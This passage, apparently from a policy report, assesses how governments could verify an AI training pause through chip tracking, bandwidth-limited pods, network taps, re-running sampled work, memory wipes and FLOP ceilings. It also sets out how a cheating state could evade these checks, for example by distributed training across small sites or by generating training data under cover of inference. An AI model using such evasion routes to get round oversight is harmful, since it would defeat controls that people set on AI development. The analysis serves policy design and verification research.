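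Eventually, software on the chips would let either government stop them at any time. Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that this software might not be ready at first, in which case the two governments could use cruder kill switches. These switches would make cheating harder, but they would also let each government shut down AI services that the other's economy depends on. Alexander guesses that Plan A's chip rules as a whole would raise chip prices by a few percent.

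Under Plan A, the number of chips in whitesites would keep growing. The researcher Tom Davidson criticizes this as adding "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect that computing to AI research if the deal broke down. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges the criticism and suggests exploring a version that limits computing instead of algorithms. In the discussion below it, a defender of the plan replies that better algorithms leak to secret projects and chips don't, so it is safer to let the monitored chip stock grow while holding back algorithms. This is a fair point about cheating, but it doesn't address Davidson's concern about the deal collapsing, which Plan A considers about as likely as not.

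### Location and licensing mechanisms on the chips

Many chips could stay with their owners if they could report their location or be made to run only with permission. The location technology is fairly advanced. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that developers have demonstrated using signal timing to check the location of H100s. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own TPUs with a similar method, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If so, the owner of about a quarter of the world's AI computing already has a working system, though it is meant to catch thieves, and Alphabet has no reason to cheat it.

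The most careful recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET judges that using timing signals to locate chips is cheaper than inspections in the long term and scales better as the number of chips grows. But it finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention, and it recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious signals. CSET was studying smugglers, whereas during a pause the owner trying to defeat the system might be a government. Even a perfect location signal also wouldn't reveal whether a chip was training a model.

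Licensing would give governments more control over chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work only with a valid license. A regulator might sign a digital permit that lets one particular chip run for a month. The chip would check the signature and stop when the permit expired, even without an internet connection. A hidden chip would then become useless without anyone having to find it, unless its owner could break the mechanism. According to the paper, the mechanism will need strong protection against tampering, possibly including tampering by states.

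American lawmakers have been wary of such controls, though Reuters reported in May 2025 that Congressman Bill Foster planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The milder Chip Security Act, in its draft form, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves other measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Stricter chip rules in general are gaining support in the Senate. On December 3, 2026, Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

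The main problem for a pause is how long secure on-chip controls would take to develop and install. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that controls able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available in months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by late 2025 and thought development would still take two to five years. They hope that retrofitting existing chips would then take one or two more, which would put a secure system for the current stock between 2028 and 2032. This timeline assumes that governments are already tracking the chips. Gathering the chips first would make it easier to return some to their owners later.

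Engineers are also building monitors that sit next to the chips instead of inside them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s, which records network traffic and repeats some of the computation to check what the chips did. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. These projects are useful, but they cover a few racks, and a pause would involve tens of millions of chips. In the next year or two, inspectors would have to rely mostly on physical custody.

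### Do inspections still depend on trust?

In July 2026, Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argued that no "trustless" verification system exists. Supporters of Plan A use that word for its system, meaning that each side could rely on it while expecting the other to cheat. According to Friedman, each government would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. The two would also need rules about what counts as evidence and someone to settle disputes, and each would worry that the other's inspectors were spies. Friedman adds that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. Most of these objections also apply to the MIRI draft.

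The retrofit design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is the best available answer to concerns about the equipment. It assumes that neither government will ever trust the other's chips. Each side would use processors it made itself to run the checks, and the two would compare results. The only parts both would have to trust are simple analog components that they could inspect. To limit spying, confidential data would never leave the building, and the host could require inspection teams whose members have mixed backgrounds and watch one another.

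The design can also work with imperfect inspections, because a government that cheats in secret has to avoid detection at every check. Suppose a monthly check has a 5% chance of detecting a particular violation. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one detection in three years is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. A government has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught is greater than the expected gain. This is more likely to hold for small violations than for a secret project that might give a country a decisive military advantage, because there may be no penalty large enough to outweigh that gain.

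Friedman's objection about the rules of evidence still stands, and the working draft largely concedes it. Cheating can cause a check to fail, but so can a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. Governments would have little to fear from the checks if they could blame every failure on a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if their rivals treated every malfunction as cheating. The working draft says the two sides must agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks, but it doesn't yet include a procedure.

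The MIRI draft has a related weakness because, read literally, it could let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. An Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries, must approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other government would still have its satellites and spies, but inspections are supposed to check those imperfect sources.

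Friedman would start with narrower obligations and limited inspections of declared civilian data centers. This is close to MIRI's own gradual route and would let the two governments learn how often the equipment gives false alarms, and practice resolving them, before either had to decide whether an alarm meant the other was secretly building superintelligence.

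## Limiting how many chips can work together

Inspectors can't tell just by counting the chips in a declared facility whether they are serving customers or training a new model. They could examine what the chips are running, but owners would object to showing their code and models to a rival government. Another option is to limit the links between chips so that they can exchange data quickly only within small groups. A company could still use the chips to run finished models, but training a large model across the whole building would take far too long.

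This limit works only if training needs much faster links between chips than inference does. Training still does, but the difference has shrunk, and researchers have now trained a fairly large model over ordinary internet connections.

### The arithmetic of links

In conventional training, the copies of a model exchange updates after every step. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, one update is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to send that much data in one direction.

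| Link speed | Where it comes up | Time to send one update |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Tbit/s | Eight data center chips with 400 Gbit/s each | 5 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s | The MIRI draft's definition of a networked cluster | 640 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | Home broadband | 44 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | A proposed limit between groups of chips | 185 days |

A training step takes only seconds. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each step took 6.2 seconds for their example, Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters. If chips worked for 6 seconds and then waited 640 seconds for an exchange, they would be idle 99% of the time.

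Inference involves much less data than training because only text goes in and out. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token in Llama's 128,000-token vocabulary takes at most 17 bits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s running Llama would read about 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, per second. To train the same model conventionally, those chips would have to send 131 gigabytes per second, about 1.5 million times as much.

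### Fixed sets and pods

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, discussed building the limit into the chips. A manufacturer would sell chips in a "fixed set", and the chips in each set could communicate quickly only with one another. O'Gara and colleagues suggest doing this by encrypting the traffic between chips. The encryption could also let an inspector verify which chips are connected.

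*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes fixed sets among its technical tools for a pause, but acknowledges that not all of these tools are ready to use. Fixed sets are mostly not an option for existing chips, because current chips lack the mechanism and engineers can't add it to chips that don't already have suitable firmware (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

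Scher and Thiergart would get a similar effect with network equipment. They would divide a data center into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a connection of just 1 Mbit/s in each direction to everything else. They chose 128 because Meta used groups of that size to train Llama, and because a pod of that size is probably large enough for efficient inference.

The 1 Mbit/s limit is low enough to slow training even if training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating developer could exchange updates 100 times less often and make each one 100 times smaller, reducing the data sent 10,000-fold. Llama's training would then need about 13 megabytes per second for each pod. A 1 Mbit/s link carries 0.125 megabytes per second, so training would take about 100 times longer than with fast links. The same link could still carry the 85 kilobytes per second that inference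 needs.

A developer could also put different layers of one model in different pods, which would then pass along intermediate results instead of updates. Scher and Thiergart find that this would be even slower. With 100-fold compression, the pods could process about 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million when Meta trained Llama. They describe all these figures as illustrative, and setting real limits would require much better data on how companies run their models.

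Under a 1 Mbit/s limit, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to watch these full-speed periods closely, because the link could also carry training updates. The limit might also force many pods to stop producing images and video, which need far more data than text.

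Limiting pods to 128 chips could do a lot to prevent frontier training, but inspectors would need smaller pods or other checks to enforce the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speeds the draft assumes, a single pod of H100s would need about 125 years to match Grok 4's training run, but only three months to reach that ceiling.

### Fitting the limits to existing data centers

Scher and Thiergart rate pods as highly feasible and think the equipment could be ready in less than two years. Technicians would replace the fast connections between pods with slow ones, probably using a new switch whose setting inspectors could see. Unplugging cables would work in the meantime. Firmware could in principle stop chips from communicating outside their pod, but a government that controls the building might tamper with the firmware.

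Newer hardware could be harder to divide. Among the standard systems Rahman lists, an Nvidia rack of 72 chips computes as fast as about 160 H100s, and Google's largest TPU pod, which links 8,960 chips, computes as fast as more than 4,000 H100s. A limit should therefore count H100-equivalents instead of chips. Splitting Google's systems into groups of 128 H100-equivalents could take much more work than unplugging a few cables.

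Inspectors would check the pods with cameras and random visits, without needing to see any code, data or models. They would also have to make sure that the approved slow cables weren't secretly fast ones and that nobody had hidden a radio transmitter in a pod. A link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. Enclosing every pod would be a large construction project, since Colossus 2 alone would have about 8,700 pods of 128 H100-equivalents, and the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running would make more than 300,000.

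A July 2026 MIRI paper describes a related device that would tap every wire carrying data into or out of a facility, remove hidden signals, and keep an encrypted record that auditors could check later. The paper proposes it for whole facilities, but something similar might work at the edge of a pod.

The limits would be easy to reverse. This is useful if researchers find a way to train large models safely, and it might make governments more willing to accept the limits. But a government that left the agreement could also restore the fast links, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a pause lasting decades would need something more permanent. The switch for loading models makes this problem worse because it lets the owner restore full speed almost immediately. Inspectors could slow a violation by storing the fast cables and network equipment elsewhere, but loading new models would then be much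 less convenient.

Pods also leave the chip stock intact. They make it harder to train a large model during a pause, but once the pause ends and the fast links are restored, the compute overhang is as large as it would have been without pods.

### Training over slow links

The main technical threat to these limits is low-communication training. The best-known method is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, first published in 2023. Several groups of chips each start with a copy of the same model and train it separately, on different data, for many steps. They then average the changes to their copies and continue from the result. If they exchange updates every 100 steps instead of after every step, they send a hundredth as much data. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

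In the trillion-parameter example, the chips train for 620 seconds (100 steps of 6.2 seconds) between exchanges, and each exchange takes 640 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. The 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, and it uses 4 bits for each value instead of 16. An exchange then takes 160 seconds, and the chips hardly have to wait. A 25 Gbit/s link is therefore more than fast enough for Streaming DiLoCo, though it is far too slow for conventional training.

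The most thorough recent tests come from Google. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s of bandwidth, while their method needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit updates.

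They also trained real models of up to 9 billion parameters with both methods. At the largest size, the low-communication model averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the conventional one. Training with less communication therefore reduced quality very little, at least with eight groups of chips.

Google then spread the training of a 12-billion-parameter model across the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran about as fast as in a single data center. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same connections. It calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large conventional run would have arranged for more bandwidth.

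The largest public training run over the internet is much bigger. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, with volunteers joining and leaving as they liked. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Meta's model on several other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Two earlier models trained over the internet, with 10 and 40 billion parameters, scored 33% and 24% on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%.

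This is impressive progress, but LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023. Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10²³ FLOP to train, which is half the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models and about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Each participant also needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every participant would have had to register under the MIRI draft.

The losses are more serious at lower bandwidths. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With eight groups of chips at 100 Mbit/s and an exchange every 100 steps, ordinary DiLoCo kept the chips busy only 36% of the time. Exchanging every 500 steps raised this to 74%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 22.7. The paper proposes a variant that avoids some of the waiting, so this tradeoff will probably improve.

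Developers also seem to be limited in how much they can compress the updates, though nobody knows the exact limit. In Google's tests, 4-bit updates raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32% and 1-bit updates by 83%. The Covenant-72B team made 2-bit updates work by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later exchanges.

Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated long-distance fiber links and found that 5 bits per value was enough for a tiny model trained to completion. At 5 bits, a 1,000-kilometer link carried three times as many updates as at 16 bits. A single bit per value was enough for a 70-million-parameter language model early in training, but Reddy says nobody has yet measured what a language model needs late in training.

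### MIRI's study of distributed training

These methods undermined the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster, which treats chips as networked if they are in the same place, have more than 25 Gbit/s between machines, or work together on the same task. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links in AI data centers but faster than almost any internet connection elsewhere. They assumed that training over ordinary connections would be impractically slow. The last clause already prohibited distributed training, but inspectors who found one small group of chips might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger cluster.

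MIRI published that post in April 2026 as a summary of a forthcoming report, and Rahman's full paper came out in May. The paper simulates secret training on many clusters, each too small to require registration, connected at 100 Mbit/s. Rahman estimates that a developer could exceed the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling with less than $2 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $31 million, about three times as much as in one place, and 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion.

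We can learn little about links from the lowest figure, since by the draft's own arithmetic a single 16-chip cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Between the other two figures, though, ten times as much computing costs more than 120 times as much, because training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

The resulting models would also be worse than models trained efficiently with the same number of FLOP in one data center. Small sites have little memory, so developers would tend to choose models that are too small for the amount of training they get. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient 2×10²⁵ run in one data center, which is about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total. His conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models therefore seems too strong, although the study shows that a developer could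 exceed the draft's much lower ceiling.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to its definition of a cluster. Previously, a group of chips counted only if its computing speed exceeded that of 16 H100s, so an owner could stay below the limit by using slower chips with plenty of memory. Now a group also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. To stay below both limits, developers must train smaller models or split each model between sites, and both are inefficient.

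According to the April post, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The full paper also gives a factor of five for sites, but it puts the extra cost at only about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 50% figure is probably safer to use, because Rahman ties it to a specific size of run. A government that wanted the model badly enough would pay either amount. The extra sites may matter more, since each one needs equipment and technicians, any of whom could report it. The April post says the new limit "closes the distributed training loophole", but the full paper says more cautiously that it makes evasion expensive and complicated but not impossible.

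All these estimates are quite uncertain. Rahman based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B did better than several of his assumptions. On the other hand, he assumes the developer has plenty of good training data and can keep the project secret for up to two years.

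### Are the limits still worth having?

Several researchers think low-communication training weakens control over AI hardware in general. Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue that it makes large training runs harder to detect and shut down. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that indirect checks on chip use are hard to protect against cheating, partly because distributed training is likely to improve.

Rahman doesn't recommend bandwidth caps as a countermeasure. He rates them highly against private groups but poorly against states, and he thinks they would place an extreme burden on everyone else. However, he is assessing caps on the internet connections of hidden sites. Because inspectors don't know where those sites are, governments would have to slow down the internet for ordinary households too. His objections aren't a good argument against limiting the links inside a declared facility, where inspectors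 can see the cables.

In a declared facility, the limits can also be far lower. In Rahman's simulation, cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 Mbit/s raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Scher and Thiergart's limit is lower still, at 1 Mbit/s. Their pods are larger than the simulated sites, so these costs don't apply directly, but the trend is a reason to set very low limits.

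Scher and Thiergart assumed that better training methods could reduce communication 10,000-fold, and this assumption has also held so far. Covenant-72B, with 146-fold compression and an exchange every 30 steps, achieved at most about a 4,400-fold reduction. Even after a 10,000-fold reduction, training Llama would need roughly 150 times as much data per second as running it. Another hundredfold reduction would remove most of that margin, and inspectors could then lower the limit only slightly before it interfered with inference.

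The 25 Gbit/s figure is no longer much use for telling which chips could train a model together, but pods with very slow links would probably still prevent frontier training for some years. These pods would be most useful early in a pause, while engineers develop checks that are harder to defeat.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a more skeptical post on the Alignment Forum, argues that bandwidth limits would hardly slow training unless governments also had several direct checks on what the chips compute and store. It adds that there would be no fundamental reason to expect the limits to slow AI research if AI systems could already invent new algorithms quickly when an agreement began.

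A change in how companies train models could cause trouble even sooner. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, which pods allow. Rahman notes that reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the initial training, and Scher and Thiergart warn that their limits might do little if most of the computing went into generating training data. A pod generating that data could look from the outside much like one answering customers' questions.

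## What the chips may be used for during a pause

Slow links limit what chips can do together, but governments would still have to decide what owners may use the chips for. They could order every AI chip switched off, or allow everything except the largest training runs. Allowing more uses would keep the chips more useful, but inspectors would need to know more about the computing done in each building.

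### The choices, from strictest to loosest

The strictest rule is to switch the chips off. Inspectors could confirm this with seals and a power meter, without learning owners' secrets, but everyone would lose the AI services they already use. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues use this rule as a fallback when the inspectorate can't verify what a group of chips is doing. The owner must then switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The fallback could affect many chips in the first months of a pause, when most other ways of checking wouldn't be ready.

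A looser rule would let owners run models that existed before the pause. The MIRI draft makes this the main permitted use, and Plan A would begin in much the same way. According to an online *Executive summary* of Plan A, the whole world would first stop all new training, probably by verifying that chips do only inference, and would resume training after long negotiations.

Governments could also allow scientific computing, such as climate simulations. This wouldn't make AI models more capable, but inspectors might confuse it with AI training. They can't distinguish training from climate, molecular or financial modeling by power monitoring alone, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The MIRI draft would let inspectors restrict the numerical precision of chips to separate simulations from training. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses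 16 or 8 bits, and an H100 is more than ten times slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. A chip limited to 64-bit arithmetic would still be useful for climate science but very poor for training. This works only if the owner can't remove the restriction, which is hard to guarantee with current chips.

Governments could go further and permit small training runs and specialized ones, such as training a hospital's model to read X-rays. The loosest option is to permit larger, general-purpose training under close supervision. The MIRI draft allows some training of both kinds.

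### The MIRI draft's limits on training

The draft sets its limits in FLOP. A common approximation is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, and inference takes two. The table uses this approximation to give an example run at each limit.

| Kind of training | Rule | Example at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any run up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | 1 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |
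| Further training of an older model, 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 1 trillion parameters, 17 billion tokens |
| A new model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 100 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |

The draft prohibits anything larger. Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, would have needed approval.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting FLOP instead, much as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

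Older models have a lower ceiling because governments can't recall models that companies have already released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Under this ceiling, people could keep using them but couldn't change them much. For a model the size of Grok 4, 10²³ FLOP is one five-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. As worded, the ceilings apply to each run, so a final treaty would need to specify how to add up successive runs on the same model.

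To get approval for a training run, a developer would give the inspectorate all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. During the run, the inspectorate could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices away, but they would still see much confidential material. Either government could also use its veto to hold up the other's harmless projects, and the draft has no obvious remedy for that.

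Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, which would cover model designs, training algorithms and ways of producing data. Besides slowing progress, the list would help expose banned research, because an unfamiliar technique in someone's code would suggest that such research had taken place. The list wouldn't cover prompting, because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters.

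The inspectorate could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exceptions would make a pause easier to accept, but they could become a serious loophole if developers of specialized products start from large general-purpose models. Inspectors would therefore probably have to test the finished model as well as read the application.

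### Accounting for chip time

Most ways of checking chips help account for how their time is used. The owner declares every job, inspectors verify the declarations, and any chip time left unaccounted for must be too short for a prohibited run.

The MIRI draft's low ceiling makes this demanding. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the chip time in a data center with 100,000 H100s. The other 1% equals 1,000 chips working full-time. At the speeds the draft assumes, these would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but would need 16 years to match Grok 4's training compute. To rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.03% of the chip time. Preventing a new frontier model is therefore much easier than fully enforcing the draft's ceiling.

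**On-site presence.** Keeping inspectors in the building takes the least preparation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at every commercial nuclear plant. Doing the same at the 96 large sites on Epoch AI's list would take about 200 people from each government, and they would cost very little compared with the hardware. Inspectors can see whether anyone adds chips or changes the cables, but they can't tell by looking at a rack whether it is being used to train a model or to answer users' questions.

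Military and intelligence agencies would also worry about spying, so the draft would allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

**Recorded network traffic.** A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for every link between a data center and the outside world. Each tap would pass on only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from its hash, but any change to the data would change the hash, so the owner couldn't alter the record afterward.

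The hashes disclose very little, but they aren't much evidence until inspectors compare them with something. A tap on the external links makes it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work but doesn't directly prevent the work. Taps on the internal cables could capture the numbers that chips exchange during training, but those cables carry far more data. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers still don't know whether they would need to amplify an optical signal after splitting it, or whether factories could make enough taps in time. A trial limited to inference would be the first step.

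### Re-running a sample of the work

The traffic record becomes much more useful if inspectors can repeat some of the work. The owner declares which model and prompt produced each answer. Inspectors choose some jobs at random, rerun them with the same model and prompts, and compare the results with the recorded hashes. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the owner must commit to the records before learning which ones inspectors will choose.

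Random sampling lets inspectors check the records with little computing. If they repeat one job in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching an owner who falsifies 1,000 jobs and a more than 99% chance of catching one who falsifies 5,000. A busy data center may handle millions of prompts a day, so inspectors would soon notice if even a tiny percentage of the records were false. The checks would use about 0.1% as much computing as the original work, or perhaps 1% if the inspectors' machines were ten times less efficient.

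An inspector who repeats a calculation to check it may get a slightly different answer, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The inspector then can't be sure whether the difference comes from rounding or from a broken rule. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. With this method, a company could no longer blame rounding for a mismatch, but engineers still have to make it work across the many chips and programs that companies use.

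Re-running also puts more secrets at risk than any other method, because the inspectors' machines have to handle the owner's model, code and customers' prompts. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would require a data center that both governments trusted, which they said would be hard to achieve. The more recent system overview proposes letting each government use its own chips, in a room with no outside connection. A very slow leak wouldn't be enough to steal a large model, but it might be enough to steal a clever algorithm, which can fit on a few pages.

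Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid most of this problem, because they use cryptography to show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the confidential parts. The system overview keeps these proofs as a backup until they mature. In one small experiment, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as running the model. That may not rule them out, since inspectors might need proofs for only a tiny sample of the output, but researchers haven't yet settled how large the sample would have to be.

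Repeating a job shows that the declared calculation happened, but not that it was inference, since an owner could accurately declare a piece of a training run. During an inference-only pause, governments could solve this by registering the hash of every approved model and its software, and rejecting any job that used something else.

Daniel Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose another solution, which doesn't require inspectors to see the code. They would limit how much data each job takes in and how much computing it uses. A prompt of a million tokens is only about 2 megabytes, while the working state of a very large model in training is 10 to 20 terabytes, several million times as much. If every job has to start from the same frozen model plus a few megabytes of input, it can't continue the previous job's training run. The idea looks promising, but it is new, and other researchers are still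 checking it.

### Clearing the memory

Inspectors also need some assurance that no undeclared jobs run between the declared ones. Training changes a model over many steps, and the chips have to store those changes as they build up. If inspectors regularly clear all the memory and reload only approved models, a secret training run loses its progress.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the first tests of this on Nvidia H200s. The inspectors send the machine a starting number, from which it calculates enough data to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply. In the tests, a processor could perform about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, but recreating a missing piece would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers in time must therefore have stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else.

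Wipes reveal no secrets, because inspectors see only the filler data. Their main drawback is lost time. Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. If inspectors did this every 48 hours, the chips would be out of use for about 1.5% of the time. But this estimate excludes the disks. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but slowed to an average of about 160. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours. The chips would then be idle about half the time, so engineers would probably have to move the disks out of the machines.

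Some memory also has to hold the software that runs the wipe. Amodo Design aims to keep this below a gigabyte, about one two-thousandth of the space a trillion-parameter model needs. A harder problem is that inspectors must wipe all connected machines, including network switches, at the same time, or the owner could move data from one to another. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a whole data center.

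### Asking the chips themselves

In hardware attestation, a chip reports what software it is running and signs the report with a secret key. This could offer the most detailed view of a chip's work, since the chip has direct access to the model and code. Reporting only hashes of the model and code could keep both confidential. Some chips already have security features of this kind, which cloud customers use to protect their data.

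However, a report is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of severe security problems, including suppliers that the other government doesn't trust, and notes that insecure chips may need replacing. Replacing tens of millions of chips would be very expensive. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a secure processor next to each existing chip, in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, and then retrofit it.

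Sensors outside the chip could check its activity without relying on what the chip reports, because every calculation uses electricity. The evidence for them is still limited. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) relied on simulated data centers because it lacked real measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used real measurements, including some of training hidden among ordinary inference, but they came from an H200 on a test rig. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead looks for signs of activity in how quickly a chip completes tasks and retrieves data, without relying on its built-in software. All of these methods could help inspectors estimate how heavily the chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements would reliably identify the type of work if a government were trying to disguise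 it, though brief access to the code would help.

### How soon the checks could be ready

People disagree about how ready verification methods are partly because they have different opponents in mind. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. That may be true of a cooperative company. Scher and Thiergart thought most methods needed years of research before they would work against a government that wants to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

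That effort has barely begun. In 2026 Amodo Design assessed 17 engineering tasks needed for Plan A's system of tapping networks and re-running work. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates parts of the system, only four were active, and most of the rest had not started or were not on track. The tasks that had not started included new kinds of network taps and software that would let inspectors reproduce inference reliably. Security for the machines that re-run the work was not on track.

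Plan A's estimate of one to two years therefore looks optimistic unless funding increases sharply. A pause that began now would have to rely on inspectors, slow links and switched-off chips. Governments could permit more uses as the other methods matured.

### When inference is part of training

All these checks are harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because it combines training and inference. Suppose a model makes ten equally long attempts at each problem and then trains on the best one. By the approximation above, inference takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes 6. The ten attempts together take 20 operations for every 6 used in training, so inference is 77% of the computing.

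If a treaty counted only the training step toward the 10²³ ceiling for older models, a developer could do more than four times as much reinforcement learning as if the attempts counted too. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and repeated self-play, so the attempts probably count, although the draft doesn't say so explicitly. Inspectors could apply that rule to a declared run, but they would have more trouble if the model had produced the attempts months earlier, in what looked like ordinary service to customers.

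The same is true of written training data. If one of Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip pods wrote text at 40,000 tokens per second, in less than 11 months it would produce as much as the volunteers used to train Covenant-72B. That text would fit on a single hard drive. A declared facility could therefore do much of the work for a hidden one without training anything itself, and the hidden site would need fewer chips. Recording outgoing traffic and searching people at the exits would help, but these facilities exist to sell text, and any customer could save it.

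Governments can't realistically prevent people from collecting the output of permitted models. They would have to focus on preventing people from training models on that data, which makes the search for undeclared chips more important.

### Research by the models themselves

Running a model can also speed up AI development by less direct means, if the model is good enough to do AI research. It could look for better training methods and test them in small experiments, many of which would be below the 10²² FLOP limit.

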